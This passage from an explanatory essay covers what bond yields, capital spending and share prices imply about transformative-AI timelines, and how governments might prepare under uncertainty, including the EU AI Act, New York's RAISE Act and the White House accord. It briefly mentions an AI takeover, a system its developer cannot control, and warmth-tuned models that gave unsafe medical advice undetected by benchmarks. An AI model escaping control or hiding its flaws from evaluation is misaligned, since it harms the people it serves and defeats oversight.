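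Andrews and Farboodi tested whether a few unusual dates produced the result. OpenAI released GPT-4, for example, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors had other reasons to buy safe bonds. The pattern held when they left out any single date, but it lost statistical significance when they left out certain pairs or trios. At long maturities, it also held when they allowed for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

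Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 version covered only 17 releases, all from 2023 and 2024, and included the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The revision nearly doubles the number of release dates, drops DeepSeek from the main sample and uses a method that better handles releases close together. The direction of the result didn't change.

Its size is hard to believe, however. Under the formula, with risk aversion of 2, investors might have responded to the average release by lowering their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Or they might have lowered their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of annual probability.

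The annual chance could fall by 2.93 points only if it was at least that high in November 2022, which implies a chance of about 59 percent over 30 years. Investors are very unlikely to have believed this before ChatGPT came out and then stopped believing it as AI got better. It would also be odd for them to expect slower economic growth after each impressive AI model. Either the simple model is wrong about what falling yields mean, or something other than AI was moving bonds on those dates.

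### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, argues that the people who become rich from AI may not be the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds. In his model, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Shareholders receive most of the gains, while workers who own few shares fear for their wages and so save more in safe assets. If these savers have an impatience of 1 percent and expect their own consumption to shrink by 1 percent a year, the formula gives a rate of zero however fast the economy grows.

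Chow and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They argued that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so even if only a small elite became extremely rich, the elite's wish to save less would dominate. Which argument is right depends on whether the elite would hold many government bonds, and in Maresca's model they mostly hold shares.

In Ricardo Caballero's explanation, good news about AI can lower bond yields without anyone becoming poorer. Rich households save more of each extra dollar than other households do. If the news raises the value of their shares, they save more and put some of that money into bonds, which lowers yields. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of his argument, cheap borrowing then helps to sustain high share prices and spending on AI.

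*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, instead looks at the American government's finances. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending, because an ageing population, not productivity, drives the cost of programmes such as Medicare. On official estimates, if productivity growth is a tenth of a percentage point slower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would therefore make the government's debt safer. Lustig and his colleagues calculate that an extra tenth of a point would raise the debt's value by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 70 basis points, though elsewhere in the paper they give 101 basis points for the same case.

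If the 70-point figure is right, investors would have needed to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.013 points each time to explain the 9-basis-point fall that Andrews and Farboodi report around the earlier set of releases. That is far more plausible than the changes in the simple model. But if bondholders were becoming less worried about default, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen too, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in it. Congress might also spend the windfall on tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

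These explanations don't account for why yields didn't rise around disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" news was mostly less good news. The average probability on another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, rose by 1.3 percentage points around the good releases and by 0.5 around the disappointing ones.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with all of them. It adds open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a sample of 23 open models and 24 closed ones. Yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. If yields responded only to AI progress, both kinds of release should have moved them in the same direction.

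Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will profit. Closed models might concentrate the gains among a few companies and their shareholders, which would fit Caballero's and Maresca's accounts, while open models might spread the gains and push rates up by leading many firms to borrow for their own AI projects. He also acknowledges that release dates might coincide with other market movements. He finds no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which weakens Andrews and Farboodi's distinction between good and bad news.

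Professionals also haven't settled whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. The bond manager PIMCO thinks AI may lower them over the medium term even if it eventually raises growth (*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*). Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve policymakers have been debating AI's effect on rates. An investor who shares PIMCO's view could expect transformative AI soon and still buy long-term bonds, so low yields alone don't show that the market expects transformative AI to take decades.

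### What spending and share prices imply

Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI must have become for the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to break even. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If that spending only replaced what wore out, and AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, the companies owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent about $2,452 billion, according to company forecasts and the paper's estimate for 2027.

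In the paper's model, a company wants capital in proportion to its productivity. If productivity is multiplied by *m*, the spending over four years should be

620 × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75 × *m*) = 2,452.

The 0.25 covers a year's wear on the old equipment, *m* − 1 is the expansion, and 0.75 × *m* covers replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. This gives an *m* of about 2.7. So unless the companies are destroying value, their AI businesses must have become roughly 2.7 times as productive.

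On its own, that jump adds only about 5 percent to GDP by 2030, because AI was a small part of the economy when the jump began. The paper then assumes a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Assumed chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

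Wachter and Wachter based the size of the jump on spending data, but set the chances at 50 percent because that represents the greatest uncertainty. So the table shows what would follow from more breakthroughs, and isn't independent evidence that they will happen by 2030.

Wachter and Wachter translate the "country of geniuses" that Dario Amodei has predicted into 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. Their combined output would be $52 trillion a year, about 22 times the AI sector's output at the end of 2027 in the Wachters' model, and reaching it would take roughly three more jumps. Planned spending up to 2027 is therefore much lower than it would be if managers were sure that Amodei's forecast would soon come true and pay off.

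Managers don't necessarily have longer timelines than Amodei, who also limits his orders in case customers pay late. Companies' spending can also make them look more optimistic about the technology than they are, because each may be building for a share of the market that they can't all win. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the whole boom could be a bubble.

They use share prices to estimate what happens after 2030. In May 2026, S&P 500 companies' annual dividends were worth 1.06 percent of their share prices. If investors want a real return of about 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. A jump that multiplies productivity by 2.7 raises it by about 170 percent, so a 4 percent chance of such a jump each year would produce average growth of about 7 percent a year (0.04 × 170 ≈ 7).

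This estimate is very rough because it treats the expected growth of the whole stock market as the growth of AI. It also leaves out share buybacks. If companies returned as much through buybacks as through dividends, the growth investors need would fall to about 5.9 percent and the annual chance to 3.5 percent. An annual chance of 4 percent means one jump every 25 years on average, but investors can't work out from share prices whether the next one is likely in 2031 or 2050.

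The model helps explain why rates could stay low. Its long-run growth averages about 7 percent a year, yet with risk aversion of 3 the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because most years bring no jump and a safe bond is most valuable in those years. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises much more, by about 3 percentage points.

Share prices are an even less reliable guide to timelines than bonds. Fear of extinction should lower them, while hope of a boom could raise them or leave them unchanged. With log utility, an extra percentage point of growth also raises the interest rate by a point, and the two effects on the share price cancel. For example, if investors want an 8 percent return and expect 7 percent growth, a share pays a 1 percent dividend. If they want 9 percent and expect 8, the dividend and the price are the same. Andrews and Farboodi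 found no lasting change in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's share price around model releases. The fall in technology shares in October 2026 is no easier to interpret, because investors were worried about costs and delayed profits.

### Whether a short timeline can make an investor rich

In a March 2026 Mercatus Center discussion, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates. If the bond market is wrong, someone should be able to profit. Chow and colleagues suggested selling long-term government bonds short, which means borrowing bonds, selling them and buying them back at a lower price once rates have risen. They estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in American government bonds alone. They also noted Paul Christiano's public statement that he was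 or had been betting against 30-year bonds.

The possible gains from betting on higher rates are large. Consider a fund of long inflation-linked bonds whose price falls about 20 percent for each one-point rise in rates. A three-point rise would cut its price by about 45 percent, rather than the 60 percent they estimate by simple multiplication, because each further rise cuts an already lower price. A short seller would have earned about 20 percent before costs from the 1.1-point rise between the end of 2022 and May 2026, whether or not AI contributed to that rise.

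An investor who is right about AI could still run out of money before the market agrees. Suppose an investor with $100 sells $300 of these bonds short. A three-point rise in rates would earn about $135, but if rates first fell by 1.4 points the investor would lose the whole $100, and the broker would probably close the position before then. Andrews and Farboodi's results suggest that an impressive new model could push rates down. A fall of ten basis points would cost this investor about $6, even if they had predicted the model.

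The bet also depends on other investors changing their minds in time. Someone who expects transformative AI in two years needs rates to rise by then or soon afterwards. If investors wait until faster growth appears in the national statistics, rates could rise several years after the capability exists. If a dangerous AI takes over suddenly, nobody will profit from the bet because the market will never correct.

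A winning bet may pay out when the winner needs the money least. In the earlier example, five years of 30 percent growth makes people about four times as rich as they would have been without it, so with log utility an extra dollar is worth about a quarter as much to them. Someone who gives that future a 20 percent chance would normally accept odds of four to one, but should ask for about 16 to one to account for the lower value of the winnings. The bet is more attractive to someone who wants to spend the money on making AI safer, but only if it pays out while there is still time to use it.

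People who borrow money to spend now can benefit without the market having to correct. If someone believes there is a 50 percent chance that humanity will be extinct in a year, a $10 loan at zero interest costs them only $5 on average, because half the time nobody will be alive to repay it. Under the less extreme beliefs in the earlier example, a 20 percent chance of extinction within ten years, borrowing makes sense at any real rate below 5.2 percent. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists with short timelines could borrow to fund AI safety work.

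The American government can borrow at such rates, but most individuals and charities pay more and can't borrow much without collateral. They also have to start repaying immediately. The loan is hardest to repay if their forecast is wrong and AI comes late, because they will owe the full amount without having become any richer.

These limits weaken the original argument from low rates. If people who are convinced of a short timeline can't borrow much and don't find the bet attractive, their beliefs will have little effect on bond prices. Prices will mostly reflect the decisions of pension funds, insurers, central banks and other large owners, many of whom have never formed a view on when AI will arrive. But large owners can act on a forecast without borrowing, by selling their longest bonds. They haven't done so on a large scale, which is some evidence that few of them expect rates to rise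 sharply.

An ordinary saver can do the same by holding short-term bonds instead of long ones. No broker can force them out of the position, and if rates rise they can reinvest at the new rate. Suppose long bonds pay an extra half a point a year. Over five years the switch costs about 2.5 percent, and it avoids a loss of about 45 percent if rates rise by three points. On average, the switch is worth making if the chance of such a rise is above roughly 6 percent and rates otherwise stay where they are. But if Maresca or Caballero is right, an AI breakthrough could lower rates, and the saver who switched would miss the gain on long bonds.

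## When governments should act before the date is known

Governments may need years to prepare for transformative AI, while a saver who fears higher interest rates can switch to short-term bonds in an afternoon. Preparing can mean passing a law, hiring people who understand the technology and building the means to test it. If governments wait until the arrival date is clear, they may not have time to do this. Many people therefore argue that governments should prepare for early arrival even if late arrival is more likely.

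### The cost-asymmetry argument

Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should risk preparing too early, because preparing too late would do far more harm. If a government prepares in the 2020s and AI doesn't arrive until 2050, it will have paid early for technical staff, test facilities and ways of tracking progress, all of which are useful anyway. But if AI arrives in the early 2030s and the government is unprepared, it may face dangerous systems without safeguards and improvise rules in a panic.

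Sarma and colleagues also give the case against acting early. Money and staff devoted to a speculative danger aren't available for present problems. Early rules can favour large companies, which can afford to comply while start-ups can't, and barriers to open-source development could concentrate power in a few laboratories. Rules might also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. These harms are spread out and slow to appear, so officials tend to give them less weight than a vivid disaster.

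Their last objection is that the asymmetry can justify almost any amount of spending, because anyone can defend one more safety measure by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. This is a serious flaw, because a finance ministry can't work out how much to spend just from knowing that one mistake is worse than the other. It needs estimates of the chance of arrival in the relevant period, the harm that the measure would prevent, and the measure's full cost.

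### A threshold with invented costs

Suppose that a permanent system of AI regulation has a lead time of three years, and that the government can buy an interim measure to cover the gap. If AI arrives within the three years, being unprepared costs 100. The interim measure removes a fifth of that harm, which saves 20. If *p* is the chance of arrival within the lead time and *c* is the cost of the measure, the measure is worth buying when

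20 × *p* > *c*.

A measure that costs 1 is worth adopting if the chance is above 5 percent, and one that costs 4 is worth adopting if the chance is above 20 percent.

The higher threshold falls between the spring 2026 forecasts of Toby Ord and Daniel Kokotajlo. Ord gave a 10 percent chance of arrival within three years, and Kokotajlo gave 28 percent within the current American presidential term. Both periods end in early 2029.

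| Forecast | Average saving | Measure costing 1 | Measure costing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 10% | 2 | Buy | Don't buy |
| Kokotajlo, 28% | 5.6 | Buy | Buy |

However, they were forecasting different events. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would reach a level of ability, while Ord's event also requires AI to be speeding up technological progress already. Ord might well give Kokotajlo's event a higher chance than 10 percent, so they may disagree less about the costly measure than the table suggests.

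The answer also depends heavily on setting the cost of being unprepared at 100. If that cost were 1,000, the thresholds would fall to 0.5 and 2 percent, and both measures would be justified under either forecast. Sarma and colleagues object that whoever chooses the size of the disaster can therefore choose the conclusion. One safeguard is to ask how much of the larger harm the measure would prevent. If it would prevent only 2 percent of the 1,000, it still saves 20, and the thresholds return to their original values.

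Diminishing returns also limit how much a government should spend. Suppose the harm would be 100, and the government can buy a series of measures that each cost 1 and remove a fifth of the harm that remains. The first saves 20, the second 16 and the third 12.8. At Ord's 10 percent, the first four are worth buying. At Kokotajlo's 28 percent, the next four are too.

The calculation is different for a measure that takes years to work, because starting it today won't help if AI arrives before it is ready. An early start matters if AI arrives after the measure would be ready but before a later start would have made it ready. Suppose a testing agency founded now would be ready in January 2029, and one founded a presidential term later would be ready four years after that. The delay does harm if AI arrives during those four years, and Kokotajlo puts the probability of that at 35 percent. If the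 early start would then save 20, it is worth 7 on average, enough to justify even the costly version. But someone who is certain that AI will arrive within two years has no reason to begin a three-year project. An earlier forecast can therefore weaken the case for slow measures, even though it strengthens the case for quick ones.

### Why the evidence comes late

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

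Developers can't always predict what a new model will do, and tests before release often fail to show how it will behave in use. Companies also keep much of what they know private, including internal test results.

Legislatures are also slow, usually taking years to pass a major law, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month. Some governments, for instance, wrote rules that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Developers then found that they could improve a model by letting it use more compute when it answers, which the threshold doesn't include.

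The dilemma doesn't by itself favour acting early or late, and Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) applies the dilemma to public bodies, which are under pressure to use AI themselves for work such as inspections and fraud detection. It cites scenarios from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that range from a plateau in AI progress to acceleration. The OECD considers the evidence too weak to rule any out, so the paper favours policies that would work tolerably well in all of them.

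In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that the uncertainty probably won't go away until the events are already happening, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible. A government that waits until then to decide is in effect choosing one of those responses.

### How fast to adopt a technology that may be harmful

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model what a government should do while it learns whether a new technology is harmful. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some of the industries that have adopted it may be unable to go back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one.

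In simplified notation, an industry should switch when

gain this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if stuck.

*μ* is the current estimate of the probability that the technology is harmful, *λ* is the annual rate at which the harm appears if the technology is harmful, and *η* is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The last term is the present value of the lasting damage and lost output.

In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful, the harm would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries that had switched to the technology would be stuck with it. The damage in an industry is between one and five times its output. The estimated chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 percent after 40. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6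 percent, the formula implies that no industry should switch for about 18 years and that all of them should have switched after a little over 40.

A faster-improving technology should take longer to spread fully. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, the first industries should switch after about nine years but the last only after almost 60. This is because the damage it could do grows with its power, and because a few years' delay sacrifices little when the benefits will keep growing far into the future. This applies only where the damage would exceed what the new technology produces. Where the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

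These numbers shouldn't guide AI policy directly, and Acemoglu and Lensman themselves call for caution. Much of the delay comes from the assumption that a harm would take 20 years to appear. If it took two years on average and everything else stayed the same, every industry would switch within about 12 years under the formula, because a few years without harm would be much more reassuring. In this model, someone who expects trouble soon should support a shorter delay than someone who expects it later.

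The model also requires the economy's growth to stay below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4 percent in the example. Otherwise the value of the future becomes infinite and the comparison becomes meaningless. So the model can't describe growth of 30 percent a year, the possibility that worries and excites people most.

Acemoglu and Lensman's more useful conclusion is that a company that bears only part of the harm will adopt the technology too early. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this, but it would require detailed knowledge of the damage. They therefore also consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which industries with little potential for harm can use the technology freely and the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date. This requires only a rough idea of where the greatest dangers lie.

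Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that time alone reveals whether the technology is harmful, as if researchers could find out in a laboratory. Gans points out that some harms appear only when people use the technology, so people learn nothing about those harms by delaying its use.

A two-year example with invented figures shows the difference. An AI product brings benefits of 1 a year at full adoption, but has a 35 percent chance of also doing damage of 3 a year. Full adoption in the first year is certain to reveal any damage, and adoption by half the possible users has a 50 percent chance of revealing it. If people have tried the product and no damage has appeared, everyone uses it in the second year. If nobody has tried it, the risk of damage is still 35 percent, and the government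 keeps the product off the market because full adoption would lose 0.05 on average. The table shows the average result over both years.

| Adoption in the first year | Government can withdraw the product | Government can't withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| Half | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

If the government can withdraw the product, it should let everyone try it. A full release loses 0.05 on average in the first year, then has a 65 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second. If adoption is permanent, a partial release is best because it limits the damage while still providing some information.

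Gans is right about many ordinary harms. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem. Yet Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, and his argument doesn't apply to catastrophes. Nobody should release a model to find out whether it helps people start a pandemic. Governments have to rely on laboratory tests for dangers like that, even if the tests are imperfect.

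### Rules that can change later

Legislation can also be hard to reverse. The interim measure costs 1 for three years, but AI might then develop in a way that makes it useless. If that happens and nobody repeals the measure for another 12 years, it costs 5 in total, and the government should have adopted it only if the chance of arrival in the first three years was above 25 percent. Kokotajlo's 28 percent would still support it, but Ord's 10 percent wouldn't. If the measure expires after three years unless legislators renew it, the threshold stays at 5 percent and both forecasts support it.

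A government can also prepare a strict measure without imposing it. Suppose it spends 0.5 now to draft the measure and train the people who would enforce it, and spends the other 3.5 only if it sees a warning that AI is about to arrive. Assume an 8 percent chance of a false alarm.

| Average result | At Ord's 10% | At Kokotajlo's 28% |
|---|---|---|
| Impose the measure now | −2.0 | +1.6 |
| Prepare it, if 80% of arrivals give enough warning | +0.5 | +2.9 |
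| Prepare it, if 50% of arrivals give enough warning | about 0 | +1.5 |

Under Ord's forecast, the measure is worth preparing but not worth imposing at once. Under Kokotajlo's, preparing is better if AI arrives with enough warning in most cases, but imposing the measure at once is slightly better if it does so in only half. People who disagree about the date could therefore agree to prepare, provided they expect a warning.

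A warning is much less certain than it looks in the table. METR could measure the acceleration at Anthropic only because the company gave it access to internal data. A government that sees only public models might learn of the decisive one too late to act. Governments should therefore also spend some of their preparation money on a way to find out what developers have built but not released.

### Resilience instead of measures built for one forecast

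Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that drastic measures designed to control superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they describe three features of "extraordinary" measures:

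- They restrict activity because of harms that people expect but haven't yet seen.
- They burden people who aren't responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal could misuse.
- They bypass the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification. Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject precaution altogether, and they regard tests before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. They mainly oppose attempts to keep dangerous capabilities out of general circulation, as governments did with nuclear weapons.

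Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable bottleneck in AI, because the methods are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. They think restrictions would delay the spread of AI by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license models, limit what researchers publish and keep adding controls as the technology spread.

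Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. In the early days of the internet, teenagers could bring down leading websites. Defenders responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. They also adopted automated tools that find weaknesses at a scale no person could match, even though attackers could use the same tools. Narayanan and Kapoor would extend such protection to hospitals, schools and power grids. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI, and whether AI becomes much more capable in 2027 or in 2040.

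A RAND paper on international competition in AI adds a strategic reason. A country that adopts AI late but manages the risks well could end up ahead of one that led in developing AI and then suffered damaging disruptions.

This is a strong case for starting on resilience now, but resilience depends on timelines more than it appears to. It requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American federal government is bad at all three and that its record so far is underwhelming. A programme that takes eight years to protect hospitals does little for them if the danger arrives in two. In that case, a restriction that delays the danger by six months could be valuable because it would give hospitals time to fix their most serious weaknesses.

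Which danger a government has in mind also matters. Better-defended hospitals and DNA screening protect people against criminals who use AI, but would probably do less against a very capable system that its developer couldn't control. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, and predicts a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years. People who agree can still support every item on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, but they won't think the list is enough.

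### Hedging against early arrival without giving up long projects

Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society hedge against early arrival by giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. But he defends projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. Such work often grows for years. For example, in 2009 Ord helped start Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members.

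Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 72 percent chance that AI arrives after January 2029 and a 37 percent chance that it arrives after January 2033. If projects are useful only when they pay off before AI arrives, one that pays off in 2033 must be worth about twice as much as one that pays off in 2029 to be an equally good choice (72 divided by 37). Ord thinks it isn't uncommon for a person's best option to be several times better than the next, so some long projects are still worth choosing even on an early forecast.

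The strongest reason to concentrate on short timelines is that preparation may matter more if AI comes early, because governments will have only what they have done by then, whereas they will have other chances to prepare if it comes late. If preparation is three times as valuable when AI arrives between 2029 and 2033 as when it arrives later, the project that pays off in 2033 must be worth nearly four times as much as the quicker one, because it misses that period. Ord accepts a related point, that work on AI safety and governance is worth more now because so few people are doing it.

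Sarma and colleagues say that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be much worse than building the means to test for it too soon. This argument holds for test facilities, which resemble the cheap measure in the example, but it doesn't justify every costly restriction proposed in the name of security. They also admit that on the shortest timelines many of the preparations they recommend wouldn't be ready in time, and they advise governments to start immediately on the ones they can carry out quickly.

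Planning for AI to arrive late affects a policy's content as well as its timing. Ord notes that if AI arrives in 2035, it will be under a different president, and perhaps with different leading companies and core technology. American limits on chip exports to China might have backfired by then, since China would have had 13 years to build its own industry. If a government prepares for AI to arrive in 2028 by writing a law around today's companies and chips, that law could fail to cover the systems it needs to control in 2035.

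## Which policies depend on the date

A law designed for 2028 might fail in 2035, but some preparations would be useful in either year. Sarma and colleagues sort policies by whether they depend on the timeline. They recommend some measures whatever the forecast, including technical staff, test facilities and forums where governments can coordinate. These would still be useful if transformative AI came from a method nobody uses today. By contrast, strict safety requirements that start soon make sense only if AI arrives early, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late.

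A government also has to know how long a measure takes to start working. The lead times in the table run from a measure's signature or, for the EU, from August 2024, when its AI Act entered into force.

| Measure | Lead time | How its value depends on the date |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, a voluntary deal with six companies | 3 to 4 months | Matters most if AI arrives before Congress legislates |
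| New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers | 9 months | Useful on any timeline |
| EU duties for general-purpose AI models | 1 year, or 2 years for fines | Useful on any timeline |
| EU duties for high-risk uses of AI | 3 years 4 months to 4 years | Too late if AI arrives in 2027 |
| New systems of support for displaced workers | Years | Useful on any timeline, most of all if job losses are sudden |
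| Limits on chip exports to China | Short | May help if AI arrives early and do harm if it arrives late |
| An agreement to slow AI development | Unknown | Most useful if AI would otherwise arrive early |

The measure with the shortest lead time is also the weakest, because nobody can enforce the White House accord.

### Which evidence each policy should wait for

Sarma and colleagues would tie security rules to demonstrated capability, such as a model's ability to help design a dangerous pathogen. To apply such rules, officials need access to models before release and staff who can test them. Real-world obstacles may still stop an attacker who has the model's help, so demonstrated capability is not a complete measure of the risk.

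They argue that support for research, computing infrastructure and training should continue at a steady rate whatever the forecasts show, because research programmes take years to mature and stopping and restarting them is expensive. Ignoring the forecasts is sensible when a government sets the total budget, but less so when it decides how to divide it. A doctoral programme that opens in 2027 will produce its first researchers in about 2032. In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo forecast a 63 percent chance that AI will match top human experts by January 2033. Someone who accepts that forecast should put more of the same budget into people who can already do the work.

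Sarma and colleagues advise basing labour policy on observed effects, such as layoffs and falling wages. This advice assumes that disruption takes years. They acknowledge that AI might automate many kinds of office work at once, and that a government can't quickly build the systems it would need to respond. Extra unemployment insurance, retraining places and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years of legislation and administration.

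In this invented example, AI eventually puts 10 percent of workers out of a job, and officials notice when 1 percent have lost theirs. They need four years to build a new benefit system, or three months to switch on one that already exists. The table shows how many workers have lost their jobs by the time help starts.

| | Losses spread over ten years | Losses spread over two years |
|---|---|---|
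| Start building when losses appear | 5% | 10%, and the last of them have waited over two years |
| Build now, switch on when losses appear | 1.25% | 2.25% |

Waiting for evidence before paying benefits works well whether job losses are fast or gradual. But if building the benefit system also waits for evidence, half of the affected workers lose their jobs before it is ready, even when losses are gradual. If AI arrives late, a system built early can still help people in an ordinary recession.

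Retraining is a riskier investment than income support because it is of little use to someone who has no job to go to afterwards. Sarma and colleagues warn that after a sudden displacement, comparable new jobs may not appear soon enough to help.

### How the legal dates compare with the forecasts

Europe's AI Act already covers the developers of general-purpose models, the kind that could become transformative. These developers have had to document their models and publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

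The delayed part of the act covers high-risk uses. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the duties for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and education from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts from August 2027 to August 2028. European legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They chose fixed dates that don't depend on when the standards are ready, so companies can't count on another extension. A system on the market before its date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly.

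The AI Futures Project's November forecast gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If that happens, Europe's rules on AI in hiring would be at most a month old when such AI arrived, and many of the systems already on sale would be exempt. Toby Ord puts the chance of transformative AI before August 2028 below 10 percent, which would make the delay matter much less.

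Delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules is most defensible if legislators use the time to improve them. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that the EU mainly gained time. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, but people with short timelines, who worry that the rules will come too late, can use her argument too. If the rules are no better in December 2027, Europe will have gone 16 months without their protection and gained little from waiting.

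American states have moved faster. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about nine months after the governor signed its final text, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports. Developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. If timelines are short, these summaries may matter most, because they give officials some information about models that the public can't use.

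The act applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Like earlier thresholds, it leaves out the compute a model uses to answer. The fines are also small. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). At its October run rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 20 minutes.

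California has required incident reports since January 2026, but gives developers 15 days to file them. A similar law in Illinois takes effect in early 2027 and adds independent audits of whether developers comply.

Federal policy still relies mainly on promises. In the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026, the signatories agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and let an independent committee of the board review the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

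CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the accord agreed in December to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Only the accord and the state laws could impose new duties on American developers in time for an arrival in early 2027, and a company that misses one of the accord's deadlines risks only embarrassment.

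Congress may legislate after Democrats take control of both houses in January. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on large AI developers. The new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027 and it took as long to come into force as New York's law, it would apply from spring 2028.

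The bill originally also barred states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's November outline would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). How much harm such a ban does depends partly on when transformative AI arrives. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objected to a proposed three-year ban, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A three-year ban starting in early 2027 would last until early 2030, close to Kokotajlo's median. Ord's forecast puts the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time below 20 percent.

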